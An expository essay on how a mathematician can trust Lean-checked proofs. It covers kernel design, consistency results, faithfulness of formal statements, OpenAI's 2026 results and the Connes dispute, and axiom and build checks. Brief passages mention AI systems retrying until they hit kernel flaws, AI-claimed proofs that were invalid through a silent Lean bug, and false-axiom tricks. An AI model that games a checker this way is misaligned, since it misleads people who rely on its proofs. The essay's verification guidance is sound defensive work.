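Testing for definitional equality is the slow and delicate part of the kernel's work. The kernel runs this test at almost every function application, because the input's type has to match the type the function expects. Fully computing both sides would often take far too long (Carneiro calls the worst case "galactically large"), so the kernel takes shortcuts. It caches pairs it has already found equal. If both sides apply the same function, it compares the inputs first, so it can match the factorial of 50 + 50 with the factorial of 100 without computing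 either factorial. It treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. It unfolds a definition and tries again only when such shortcuts fail.

No procedure can tell in every case whether two Lean expressions are equal. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) presents the argument. For any Turing machine (an idealized computer), one can write a Lean expression that, under a suitable false assumption, unfolds once for each step the machine runs and becomes a fixed value if the machine halts. A procedure that could always tell whether the expression equals that value could also tell whether any given machine halts, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

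Lean's test for whether two expressions are equal is incomplete. It can match A with B and B with C but fail to match A with C. When the test fails or runs out of time, the kernel rejects the proof, so incompleteness can block a correct proof but never makes the kernel accept a false theorem. A faulty shortcut that declares two different expressions equal is dangerous, because someone could use it to turn a proof of one statement into a proof of another.

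### Protected theorems and stored proofs

The check described so far starts from a finished proof term, but Robin Milner designed a kernel that doesn't need one. According to Paulson, Milner's first proof checker, at Stanford, ran into trouble because the proofs took up too much memory. He then built LCF at Edinburgh, along with ML, a programming language in which users could write their own proof-finding programs. In LCF, theorems are values of a special type, thm. Only the kernel can create these values, using a small set of functions, one for each rule of inference. For example, the function CONJ takes theorems φ and ψ and returns the theorem "φ and ψ", along with any assumptions they depended on.

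A user's program can call these functions in any order, but ML gives it no other way to produce a theorem. A faulty program may fail to prove anything, but it cannot produce a false theorem. The example above would take five calls: assume p, assume p → q, apply modus ponens, then discharge each assumption. The result is a value of type thm that contains the statement, and the system can discard the steps to save memory. Isabelle and HOL Light descend from LCF. Paulson (2021) points out in *Ackermann's Function in Iterative Form* that the memory saving still matters. The choice of programming language also matters, because the language has to protect the kernel from errors in the rest of the system.

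Lean and Rocq keep the proof term, as N. G. de Bruijn's Automath project did. Paulson also counts Rocq among LCF's descendants because it too has a small kernel that determines what is a theorem. Stored proofs are long. In a passage quoted in *The "de Bruijn factor"*, de Bruijn estimated that careful mathematics becomes perhaps 10 or 20 times longer in Automath, though he found that this factor does not grow as the text goes on.

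The extra length lets other programs repeat the check. Lean can write a proof and everything it depends on to an export file, which a program that shares no code with Lean can then check. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, had 36 entries in November 2026, in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Its largest test of a correct proof file is Mathlib, at 5.9 gigabytes. Lean's official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check it, and the fastest entry took about one minute. In a mailing-list thread with Makarius, an Isabelle developer, Randy Pollack pointed out that Rocq had a stand-alone checker and asked what Isabelle's equivalent was.

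The two designs leave the number theorist with different evidence. An LCF system normally gives her a report that a program with an intact kernel ran to the end. If she doubts the report, she has to run the whole development again on the same system. A stored proof is a text that she can check with a program of her choice. She could even write that program herself. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such checkers, says that this is "not an afternoon project" but that amateurs can manage it. She would still have to believe that the program she chose ran correctly, but she would not have to rely on any particular program.

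### Why the author of a proof does not matter

The guide quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant meets this criterion if it produces proofs in a small core language, even if it uses complicated methods to find them. Anyone deciding whether to believe a proof can then ignore possible errors in the search and rely on a fairly small program that checks the result.

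The validity of a proof therefore does not depend on its origin, because none of the rules refers to an author. In the example, line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 whether k h came from a student, a search program, or a language model that had already produced a thousand wrong terms.

Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, relied on this at a large scale. They took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as the commutative law, and determined for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws whether the first implies the second. Volunteers proved some of the answers by hand, and automated provers and brute-force searches supplied most of the rest. The hardest case took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. Human moderators could not have reviewed all these contributions, so people submitted them in Lean, and no one had to judge how reliable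 a contributor or a search program was.

A proof's origin can still matter because an author who is looking for a flaw in the kernel is more likely to hit one than an author who isn't. This worry is more serious when the author is an AI system that tries again after every rejection.

### How large kernels are, and what else they contain

The de Bruijn criterion helps more when the kernel is smaller. HOL Light's kernel had about 396 lines of code in September 2016, not counting blank lines and comments, according to the web page *HOL Light*. That is around ten printed pages. Lean's kernel is much larger, though nobody seems sure by how much. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked other Lean users in February 2025 how many lines one has to trust. Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 for Lean's own kernel, which would fill a 500-page book, and 6,000 to 8,000 for each of two separately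 written checkers, lean4lean and nanoda, including parts that only display results. He added that he was no great authority and that the kernel's boundary is not sharp. Other users' estimates go down to a couple of thousand lines. Some proof assistants, such as Agda, have no small core. In the mailing-list thread *Small Kernel* (2019), an Agda contributor explains that a core language would have made many of its features harder to add.

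Lean's kernel is bigger than HOL Light's partly because it adds features to the bare logic, mainly inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their elements. The natural numbers, for example, are built from 0 and suc. From such a definition the kernel generates a principle of induction and a rule for computing with it. The kernel also has to reject definitions that would make the logic inconsistent. Suppose someone defines a proposition Bad whose only way of being proved is mk, which turns any proof of "Bad implies False" into a proof of Bad. Given a proof b of Bad, we can unpack the proof g of "Bad implies False" inside it and apply g to b to get a proof of False. This defines a function f : Bad → False. But then mk f is a proof of Bad, so f (mk f) is a proof of False, from which any statement can be proved. The derivation uses only application, the function rule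 and unpacking, so the kernel can block it only by rejecting the definition of Bad.

The kernel also includes arithmetic for large numbers. Written with suc, one million is a string of a million symbols, and multiplying two such numbers is impractical. The kernel therefore stores numbers as computers usually do, and Carneiro lists 15 operations it carries out directly, among them addition, multiplication and division. For 2 + 2, it normally skips the calculation above and uses ordinary computer arithmetic. The answer is right only if that arithmetic agrees with the two equations that define addition. Before using this shortcut, Carneiro's checker tests that the definition of addition satisfies both equations. Agreement for all numbers then follows by induction, provided the arithmetic library adds correctly. Lean's kernel also has built-in support for text strings, quotients (types that treat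 related elements as equal) and extracting the components of a structure.

These additions make the kernel faster or more convenient to use, but each also gives a reader more code to understand. The number theorist who wants to check for herself that the program accepts only valid steps must do far more work for Lean than for HOL Light.

### Errors in the theory and errors in the program

A kernel can accept a proof of a falsehood for two different reasons, and Bad illustrates both. One is an error in the theory. If Lean's rules allowed definitions like Bad, a kernel could follow those rules perfectly and still accept a proof of False. Gottlob Frege's 19th-century logic had such an error. It let every property define a set, and Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. A flawless program for checking proofs in Frege's system would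 have accepted Russell's proof.

Alternatively, the rules might forbid Bad while the code that looks for forbidden definitions misses some of them. That would be an error in the program, called a soundness bug. Kernels, including Lean's, have had such bugs. A second kernel written by different programmers may well avoid the first one's bug, but it would not protect against an error in the theory, because its programmers would implement the same faulty rules.

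Mathematicians can investigate the theory by proving things about it. In his 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, Carneiro proved that Lean's theory is consistent, meaning that it contains no proof of False, if a certain extension of standard set theory is consistent. Standard set theory is ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms with the axiom of choice. The extension adds inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach them. In symbols, the result in the thesis abstract, which Broekhoff reproduces, is:

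Con(ZFC + {there are n inaccessible cardinals | n < ω}) ⟹ Con(Lean)

Con(T) means the theory T is consistent, and n < ω means n ranges over the natural numbers, so the extension has one extra axiom for each n. "Lean" here includes its three standard axioms, one of which is a version of the axiom of choice.

The proof translates Lean into set theory. Every type becomes a set, and every term becomes an element of its type's set. A true proposition becomes a set with one element, and a false one becomes the empty set. A proof of False would therefore have to be an element of the empty set, which has none. The translation needs inaccessible cardinals because Lean arranges its types in an endless series of levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like Russell's, and representing these levels takes larger and larger sets. A single proof uses only finitely many levels, so finitely many inaccessible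 cardinals are enough for it. The assumption cannot be weakened, because for each n one can construct a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals inside Lean, so if Lean is consistent, that theory is too.

Consistency alone is a weak reason to believe a theorem. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), give the example of ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory (by Gödel's incompleteness theorem), yet one of its theorems is false. They therefore proved something stronger about statements φ of second-order arithmetic, which concern natural numbers and sets of natural numbers:

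ZFC∞ ⊢ φ_Z if and only if CIC⁺ ⊢ e : φ_C for some term e

Here ZFC∞ is the set theory with inaccessible cardinals, CIC⁺ is Lean's theory, ⊢ means "proves", and φ_Z and φ_C are the natural translations of φ into the two languages. So if Lean's rules allow a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, the set theory proves it too. The Riemann hypothesis is also equivalent to a statement of this kind. A mathematician who already trusts the set theory can therefore accept whatever Lean's rules prove about such statements. She can reach that conclusion by working through a proof, without evidence of how Lean has performed.

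Both results describe rules on paper, and the rules have changed since 2019. Lean 4 moved more complicated inductive types into the kernel and added a new rule of definitional equality for structures. Carneiro writes that his consistency proof therefore no longer applies directly, although later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. He also reports an error in the thesis, in a lemma behind the claim that a term has only one type, up to definitional equality. He still believes the claim, and the consistency result still holds because it can be proved without the lemma. But a proof that a Lean checker is correct would need some form of the claim, which for now is a conjecture.

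## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

Suppose the kernel has no bugs and its rules are sound. The number theorist then knows that the formal statement is true. But she wants to use the Riemann hypothesis, and she can do that only if the formal statement expresses it correctly. If the statement covers only some of the zeros she cares about, her own deductions fail even though all 17 million lines of the proof are correct.

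Randy Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) divides the reader's task into two questions. The first is whether a text is a proof in a given formal system, which a simple program can check. The second is what the text proves. Pollack treated this as an informal matter, because he thought nobody comes to believe a theorem without some experience of understanding it.

Mismatches happen in practice. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. Four specialists in optimization, with two assigned to each paper, compared 494 formal statements from 20 papers with the originals and judged 473 faithful. They did not judge the other 21 (about 4%) faithful, although Lean had accepted the developments containing them with no gaps in the proofs. Assuming key facts that the proof should have derived was one kind of unacceptable change.

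### How to read a formal statement

Here is a Lean statement that there are infinitely many primes:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, N ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The formal statement means that for every natural number N there is a natural number p such that N ≤ p and p is prime. Because "for every" comes before "there is", each N may have its own p. If the two quantifiers were swapped, the statement would mean that a single prime is at least as large as every natural number, which is false.

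Losing a condition also changes what a theorem claims, and the effect depends on where the condition appeared. If a theorem about all even numbers loses the word "even", it claims more than before. If the line above loses `N ≤ p`, it claims only that some prime exists. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lost condition in OpenAI's published mathematics. A manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape made of points, edges and triangles), but the Lean version omits this requirement, as its documentation states.

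The reader also has to check the definitions. Suppose an author doesn't use Mathlib's `Nat.Prime` and instead defines a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself. Then 1 is prime, so a theorem that every number factors into primes in only one way becomes false, although there are still infinitely many primes. Definitions depend on other definitions, so the reader can have many layers to check, but can skip the proofs. For the main theorem of one Lean project on Brownian motion, Qiu and colleagues report 227 connected items, from which a tool selected 14 for a person to read.

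Conventions are harder to spot, because the symbols look familiar. Consider:

```
∃ x y : ℕ, 0 < y ∧ x ^ 2 - 2 * y ^ 2 = 0
```

In Lean, the statement that x² − 2y² = 0 for some positive x and y in ℕ, the natural numbers, looks like the claim that x² = 2y². That would make the square root of 2 a fraction, which the ancient Greeks knew it isn't. Yet Lean accepts a one-line proof with x = y = 1, because subtraction in ℕ stops at zero, so 1 − 2 = 0. If the author writes ℤ, the integers, instead of ℕ, the statement is false and has no proof.

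Division causes similar trouble. In Mathlib one can prove

```
∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
```

by taking x = 0, because the library sets 1/0 equal to 0. A function of type ℝ → ℝ → ℝ must return a value for every pair of inputs, so division by zero has to return something. The convention leads to no contradiction, since the theorem that (a/b) · b = a carries the condition b ≠ 0. But textbook authors assume that nobody divides by zero and often don't say so. A formula copied from a textbook into Lean acquires a meaning at zero that its author never considered.

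A theorem can also be true because it is about nothing:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n > 2) (h₂ : n % 2 = 0) (h₃ : n % 4 = 1) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n
```

The name and the second line suggest Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But `n % 4 = 1` means that n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, which no even number does. Anything follows from contradictory hypotheses, so the proof takes one line and uses no facts about primes.

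The contradiction is easy to see in an example this short, but in a real project it can be several definitions down. Qiu and colleagues trace one case in FormalSLT, a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, through a repair titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS". The theorem concerns a sequence of random quantities, which we can think of as a gambler's gains in a fair game, where the expected gain before each round, given everything known so far, is zero. The faulty version also required each gain to be known before its round. But a known quantity equals its own expected value, so the theorem applied only when every gain was zero. The repair moved the requirement one round later.

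### What appears on the screen

The kernel checks a term, but the reader sees text that software has produced from that term. Freek Wiedijk pointed out in *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) that this conversion can mislead. He called a proof assistant Pollack-inconsistent if it can print a theorem as text that means something different when read back in. Many systems in use at the time were Pollack-inconsistent. A user of such a system can believe she has proved a statement that is actually false, even though the kernel has made no mistake.

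Accurate notation can still be easy to misread. Lean marks a conversion from one kind of number to another with a small arrow, so both ↑(a / b) and ↑a / ↑b can appear in a statement about real numbers. If a and b are the natural numbers 1 and 2, the first expression is 0, because division of natural numbers rounds down before the conversion, and the second is one half. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, adds that the code in a project can change what a notation or a conversion means. A reader who knows Lean well may then misread a line because she assumes it has its usual meaning. One defence is to put the statement in a separate file that the prover cannot alter, and have a tool confirm that the proof proves that statement.

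### A quantifier in the Kepler conjecture

Careful people make these mistakes too, although it can be hard to say whether something is one. The Flyspeck project, led by Thomas Hales, produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74%. The project worked with a bound for finite regions. In a ball of radius r, the density of a packing is at most

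π/√18 + c/r

where c is a constant. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, report an observation that Scharf made in 2017 about Hales's written blueprint for the project. In Hales's version, each packing may have its own c. Kallel and El Louadi say that the intended statement needs one c for all packings, and they count this as a displaced quantifier.

The two versions differ, but the weaker one is enough for the Kepler conjecture as people usually state it. For any one packing, c stays fixed as r grows, so c/r goes to zero and the density in the limit is at most π/√18. With a single constant for all packings, we would also know how large a container has to be before the bound is close to π/√18 for *every* packing. Whether there is a mismatch therefore depends on which theorem Hales meant to prove, and the formal text can't settle that. Hales openly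 chose the finite version, and his formal statement leaves out the step of letting r grow, which connects the bound to the conjecture.

### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten research problems, most of them open for decades. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

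Kallel and El Louadi found that the Lean proofs come to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, about a quarter of one percent of the total. OpenAI had put the statements in twelve separate files so that people could inspect them. Someone who trusts the proof checking therefore has very little to read. The statement of the result on Connes's rigidity conjecture, which became the subject of a dispute, is 223 lines long.

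Those few lines are hard to read, though. The twelve files support their 38 theorem statements with 218 definitions of their own. The file on the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that matters for cryptography, has 40, including its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The statements about Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups need only three each. The Connes file has 22, and a reader needs to know both von Neumann algebras and Lean to judge them. Kallel and El Louadi think very few people know both, and that the number will not grow just because AI systems produce more theorems.

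OpenAI labels the whole collection "agent-reviewed" in its own records. Kallel and El Louadi first take this to mean that no human expert checked the statements. Later they say, more carefully, that the label shows what the company recorded and cannot rule out that somebody read them.

A similar question has come up about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In September, Gusev and Bernal Neira noted that checking the Lean statement against the mathematical claim was still part of an unfinished review. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes a later preprint, which argues that an estimate in the written proof does not match its Lean counterpart. The preprint presents this complaint separately from any verdict on the written proof. Such a mismatch would mean that the written and formal proofs differ and that only the formal one has been checked, but it would not affect the formal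 theorem, provided that the theorem is stated correctly.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Mathematicians can turn any group (a collection of symmetries, for example) into an algebra of operators on a Hilbert space, which is like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. This algebra, called the group von Neumann algebra, usually loses much of the information about the group. In 1982 Alain Connes conjectured that nothing is lost when the group has two properties. The first is having infinite conjugacy classes (ICC), which means that the group is infinite and each element x other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates g x g⁻¹. The second is Kazhdan's property (T), which means roughly that whenever the group acts on a Hilbert space and almost fixes some vector, it exactly fixes some nonzero vector. A counterexample to the conjecture would be two groups with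 both properties that differ in structure but produce the same algebra.

OpenAI announced an infinite family of them. Kallel and El Louadi report that, within a day, a critique appeared whose author claimed to have traced the entire Lean development and found that the groups were not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it. Commentators found an apparent mistake in the critique's group theory, then noticed that the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website and that the text looked machine-written. Some people asked language models who was right. On 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved.

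They treat it as a dispute about fidelity that nobody can settle by reading the statement alone, because it concerns whether certain lemmas apply to the groups that OpenAI constructed. That seems wrong. By their own account, the formal theorem explicitly includes the ICC condition, defined in the standard way. The theorem states that groups with certain properties *exist*, so it doesn't matter which groups the proof uses or how it uses the lemmas to get them. If the kernel and the axioms are sound, those groups are ICC. A critic would have to find a fault in the checking or in one of the 22 definitions, or fall back on claiming that the manuscript describes different groups from the Lean file. So having the right person read 223 lines would have done much to end the argument.

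One of those definitions did need such a reader. The Lean version of property (T) considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe (level of types) as the group, and Kallel and El Louadi leave it to experts to say whether this misses anything. It misses nothing for OpenAI's groups, because they are finitely generated and therefore countable. Suppose such a group almost fixes a vector in some enormous Hilbert space. The group can move that vector to only countably many others, and together they span a subspace small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe. The Lean definition then gives a nonzero vector in the copy that the group fixes, and the group also fixes the corresponding vector in the original space.

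The conjecture has now been refuted, mostly by other means. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives two explicit counterexample groups, found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's and OpenAI's constructions both combine an abelian group with a second group that acts on it. Both rely on the fact that the von Neumann algebra can stay the same while the abelian group's addition, or the way the second group respects it, changes. In OpenAI's basic pair, one group has elements of order four and the other has none. Zhou's two groups are built from the same abelian group and the same acting group, and differ only in the action.

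In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Levent Alpöge as saying that Claude Fable had solved five of the ten problems, including the Connes problem, within a day of his trying. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a manuscript on Anthropic's website, presents yet another pair of such groups.

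OpenAI's theorem is stronger than these. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) wrote on 10 September that Zhou's work confirms that the conjecture is false but does not reproduce the infinite family. Their own review project contains only one assessment of that chapter, which found no substantive error. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, credits OpenAI with the disproof and explains why the infinite family matters. Sorin Popa had asked whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can share an algebra. A single pair leaves that question open, but an infinite family shows that the answer is no. People therefore still depend on OpenAI's Lean proof and those 22 definitions for the answer to Popa's question.

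### Why nobody can prove fidelity

It would be convenient if a program could check the statement as well as the proof. Kallel and El Louadi argue that none can, using an idea from the philosopher James Fetzer. In 1988 Fetzer argued that a formal proof about a computer program cannot establish how a physical machine will behave, because a proof only relates formal objects to one another and the machine is not a formal object. Kallel and El Louadi put a mathematical question in the machine's place:

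1. A mechanical proof of a match needs a formal text on both sides.
2. The informal question Q, which mathematicians learn from papers, seminars and examples, is not a formal text.
3. So to prove that the formal statement S matches Q, someone first has to write Q down formally, as S′.
4. Whether S′ matches Q is the same problem over again.

The regress stops only when somebody judges, without a formal proof, that some formal text means Q.

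This argument is sound, but it does not support Kallel and El Louadi's conclusion that the judgement has to be human and that no tool could ever make it. The regress rules out a proof of fidelity, but a machine might still judge fidelity well, since a language model, like a person, can compare S with Q without first formalizing Q. Whether it compares them well has to be tested.

The judgement can be easy despite the regress. Anyone who knows the notation can see that the first statement in this section means there are infinitely many primes. Readers of ordinary papers have always had to understand theorems without a proof that they have understood them.

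Kallel and El Louadi are more persuasive about what readers lose. Someone who works through a proof line by line learns, without trying to, whether the theorem means what it seems to mean. In the example with the square root of 2, the proof consists of x = y = 1, and any reader would notice at once that something was wrong. When nobody reads the proof, this check doesn't happen, so someone has to examine the statement deliberately.

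### Making a mistake less likely

The simplest precaution is to use Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist. If a definition supports hundreds of theorems that mathematicians recognize, an error in it would probably have made one of them fail. Rute suggests tracing unfamiliar definitions back to ones in common use. His example is the strong prime number theorem, which an AI system called Gauss had just proved in Lean. Its statement needs only one definition from outside Mathlib. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization applies the same policy to its problems, which should be expressible mostly in Mathlib's terms, with perhaps a page of additions. People review each problem before adding it.

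However, research-level problems often need definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain. Statements built from good definitions can also be misleading, as the claim about the square root of 2 is, even though it uses only standard definitions.

For new definitions, Rute recommends proving theorems that work like unit tests in programming. To test a definition of property (T), one could prove that every finite group has it and that the integers don't. A stronger test is a theorem that only the intended notion satisfies. Rute says the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a proof Peter Scholze had asked people to check, did this for its definitions. The tests are formal statements too, so the regress applies to them. But they are usually simpler than the original definition, and a wrong definition would go unnoticed only if it happened to pass all of them.

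A theorem's hypotheses need a similar test, which is to find an example that meets them all. The example has to be of the kind the theorem is about. Otherwise a faulty theorem can pass, as the one in FormalSLT would have with a gambler whose gains are always zero.

Two people can also formalize the same theorem separately and then prove that their definitions are equivalent, for instance that any group with property (T) in one author's sense also has it in the other's, and vice versa. Proving only that the two versions of the theorem are equivalent is uninformative once both have proofs, because any two true statements are equivalent. For example, "2 + 2 = 4 if and only if there are infinitely many primes" is a theorem. Even if the definitions agree, both authors may have misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way.

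Sometimes a formal statement is recognizably wrong because it is too easy to prove or disprove. The instructions to an AI auditor in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) suggest that it look for a simpler proof or a disproof, and treat either as a sign that the formalization is wrong.

AI systems can also compare the statements directly. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from 18 Lean projects; 110 of the pairs did not match. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, while answering "no match" every time would have scored 56%. However, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the answers used for scoring, and a person decided only the cases it found uncertain. The score therefore partly measures how far two related models agree, and they could make the same mistakes.

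At that level of accuracy, an AI reviewer is useful for finding statements to check more closely. Restricting what the reviewer decides can also limit the damage from its mistakes. In LeanTrail, the system described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), a language model judges only whether a Lean statement matches the paper, while ordinary programs trace which results have complete proofs. A mistake by the model can attach the wrong meaning to a theorem, but it cannot make an unproved result count as proved.

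### Whether the remaining judgement rests on experience

After all these precautions, someone must still judge what the formal text means. It matters to the number theorist whether that judgement introduces an empirical premise.

In Fetzer's original case, knowing that a machine will behave as a program specifies requires knowing about its circuits and the laws of physics. A mathematical question isn't a physical object, so checking that a formal statement matches it has different requirements. Someone who understands both the infinitude of primes and Lean's notation can see without any measurement that the formal line expresses it. Learning the two languages took experience, but that experience isn't evidence for the match. The argument about property (T) and universes is a harder case of the same kind. It uses mathematics to answer a real doubt about whether the formal statement says what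 was meant.

What Connes *meant* is a historical fact that people learn from documents, and the documents can leave room for choice. Zhou distinguishes the original conjecture, about all ICC groups with property (T), from a narrower version that Cyril Houdayer formulated for certain groups arising in geometry. The counterexamples refute the original but not Houdayer's version. Anyone who reports that "Connes's conjecture is false" therefore relies on some knowledge of which statement people call by that name. But the number theorist doesn't need to know what anyone else calls the proposition if she reads the formal statement, understands it and uses exactly that proposition in her own proof.

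She does depend on an accurate copy of the text. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an early objection to another of OpenAI's ten results, a theorem about quantum games. The manuscript contained the probability of a failure, written as a symbol with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed the expression to the probability of a success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it once they saw the typeset page. A smudge can do the same to a proof on paper. This dependence is physical, and it is a reason for doubt only when there is some sign that the copy is bad. Wiedijk's examples are such a sign for proof assistants that print ambiguously, so anyone using one of them needs either to have evidence that the display is accurate or to look at the underlying term.

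All this assumes that she reads the statement and its definitions herself. If she accepts a definition because it is in Mathlib and many people have used it, she relies on a track record. If she accepts the statement because specialists or an AI reviewer approved it, she relies on their word. By Burge's test both are empirical premises, and most users of a formal theorem will rely on some of them. They can replace these premises with their own understanding more easily than they could for the kernel, because they don't have to read any code. A number theorist could easily do this for the Riemann hypothesis, but even a specialist would need some days for the closest vector problem, which uses custom Turing machines.

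## Checking the axioms and rerunning the proof in isolation

The number theorist understands the formal statement and now has to find out whether the accompanying files prove it. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof whoever wrote it, but she receives Lean source code, not a bare list of steps for the kernel. Source code can contain gaps, extra assumptions, and programs that run while Lean reads it.

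She can deal with these in six steps. Most of them appear in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, which orders its checks from weakest to strongest.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for `sorry`, the word that marks an unproved gap | Gaps that the author left in plain view | Gaps in files she didn't search, or that a faulty command left without a warning |
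| 2. List the axioms the theorem uses and compare them with Lean's three standard ones | Gaps anywhere in the project, and added assumptions | Theorems that never went through the kernel, and forged lists |
| 3. Look in the same list for answers taken from compiled code | Calculations that the kernel didn't do | The same as step 2 |
| 4. Rebuild the project from source in a sandbox, which stops programs from changing anything outside it | Source that doesn't compile, and attempts to tamper with the rest of the computer | Programs that interfere with Lean during the build |
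| 5. Export the finished proof as plain data | Nothing yet, but the author's programs cannot run in step 6 | Any error in the proof |
| 6. Recheck the data in a fresh process, against a statement file the author could not touch | Altered statements, hidden axioms and theorems that skipped the kernel | A wrong statement in the trusted file, or a bug in the kernel |

### Gaps and added assumptions

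A Lean author who wants to postpone part of a proof writes `sorry` in its place. Lean shows a warning and treats that part as proved. Searching the main file for `sorry` can miss a gap, because the proof may cite a lemma in another file, and that lemma's only proof may be `sorry`. Even then, Lean's editor puts two blue check marks beside the theorem to show that the kernel has accepted its proof.

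The warning can also fail to appear. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that affected a command for finding useful lemmas. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid because of this bug. According to a history compiled by the Lean user Niels Voss, the command could fail and silently leave a `sorry` behind.

Listing the axioms would have exposed those proofs. Internally, `sorry` is an axiom that proves anything, and the command `#print axioms` names every axiom that a theorem uses, whether directly or through its lemmas. An ordinary proof uses at most these three:

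- Propositional extensionality: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- Quotient soundness: if a quotient type is built to identify two elements, they are equal in it.
- Choice: there is a function that picks an element from any type known to have one.

Whether these three deserve belief is a separate question. Any other name on the list means the theorem depends on a further assumption. In the worst case, an author declares the theorem itself as an axiom and then "proves" it by citing that axiom. Added axioms can also be used honestly. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, could imagine accepting an axiom that stands for an important earlier result too hard to formalize, although he thought every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The kernel has then checked only that the theorem follows *if* the earlier result is true, so the number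 theorist needs other grounds for that result.

### Answers from compiled code

The kernel can calculate by its own rules, as it could with 2 + 2, but large calculations take it too long. For these, Lean has a shortcut called `native_decide`, which translates a calculation into machine code, runs it and, if the answer is "true", adds that answer to the proof as an axiom. Someone could use it to establish that a large number is prime. The only ground for the new axiom is that a program gave that answer, so the formal proof then relies on the same kind of evidence as Kripke's printout.

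Anyone who accepts such an axiom relies on Lean's compiler and on the faster code that programmers have substituted for many of the library's functions. The kernel uses only a function's logical definition, while the compiled program runs the substitute. If the definition and the substitute differ on even one input, the result can be a false axiom.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found such a disagreement in a function that extracts part of a text. In an extreme case, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave a non-empty one, which together imply that an empty text is not empty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks beside the result. The kernel correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom.

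The axiom list exposes the trick because it contains a fourth entry that names the compiled calculation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the genuine formalization of the theorem, which runs to 13 million lines, uses only the three standard axioms and has no gaps. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a first repair about three hours after the fault was reported and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. Voss's history, from December 2025, lists several earlier proofs of False that used compiled code.

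Until early 2026, every use of the shortcut appeared in the list under the same general axioms. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced that each compiled calculation would get its own axiom, with a link to the place in the source that produced it. A reader can now see exactly which answers she would be taking from the compiler. If there are only a few, she can try to establish each one another way.

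People differ on how much this shortcut matters. In July 2025 the company Harmonic presented International Mathematical Olympiad solutions that used it. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, checked each use by hand and concluded that they were fine, if a bit scary. Benchmarks now tend to be stricter. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests AI systems on open problems, rejects any proof with an axiom beyond the standard three. The shortcut clearly matters for the number theorist, because to defend an answer from compiled code she has to cite the reliability of a compiler, which is an empirical premise by Burge's test.

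### Why a successful build is weak evidence

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and building a project runs programs that the project contains. Mathematicians use this to add their own notation and proof-finding commands, but it also means that a stranger's proof could run harmful code when it is built. In a July 2026 blog post quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes receiving a 1,076-line Lean file written by an AI model. Before compiling it, he looked through it to make sure it wouldn't delete the files on his hard drive. Nobody could look through the millions of lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof that way.

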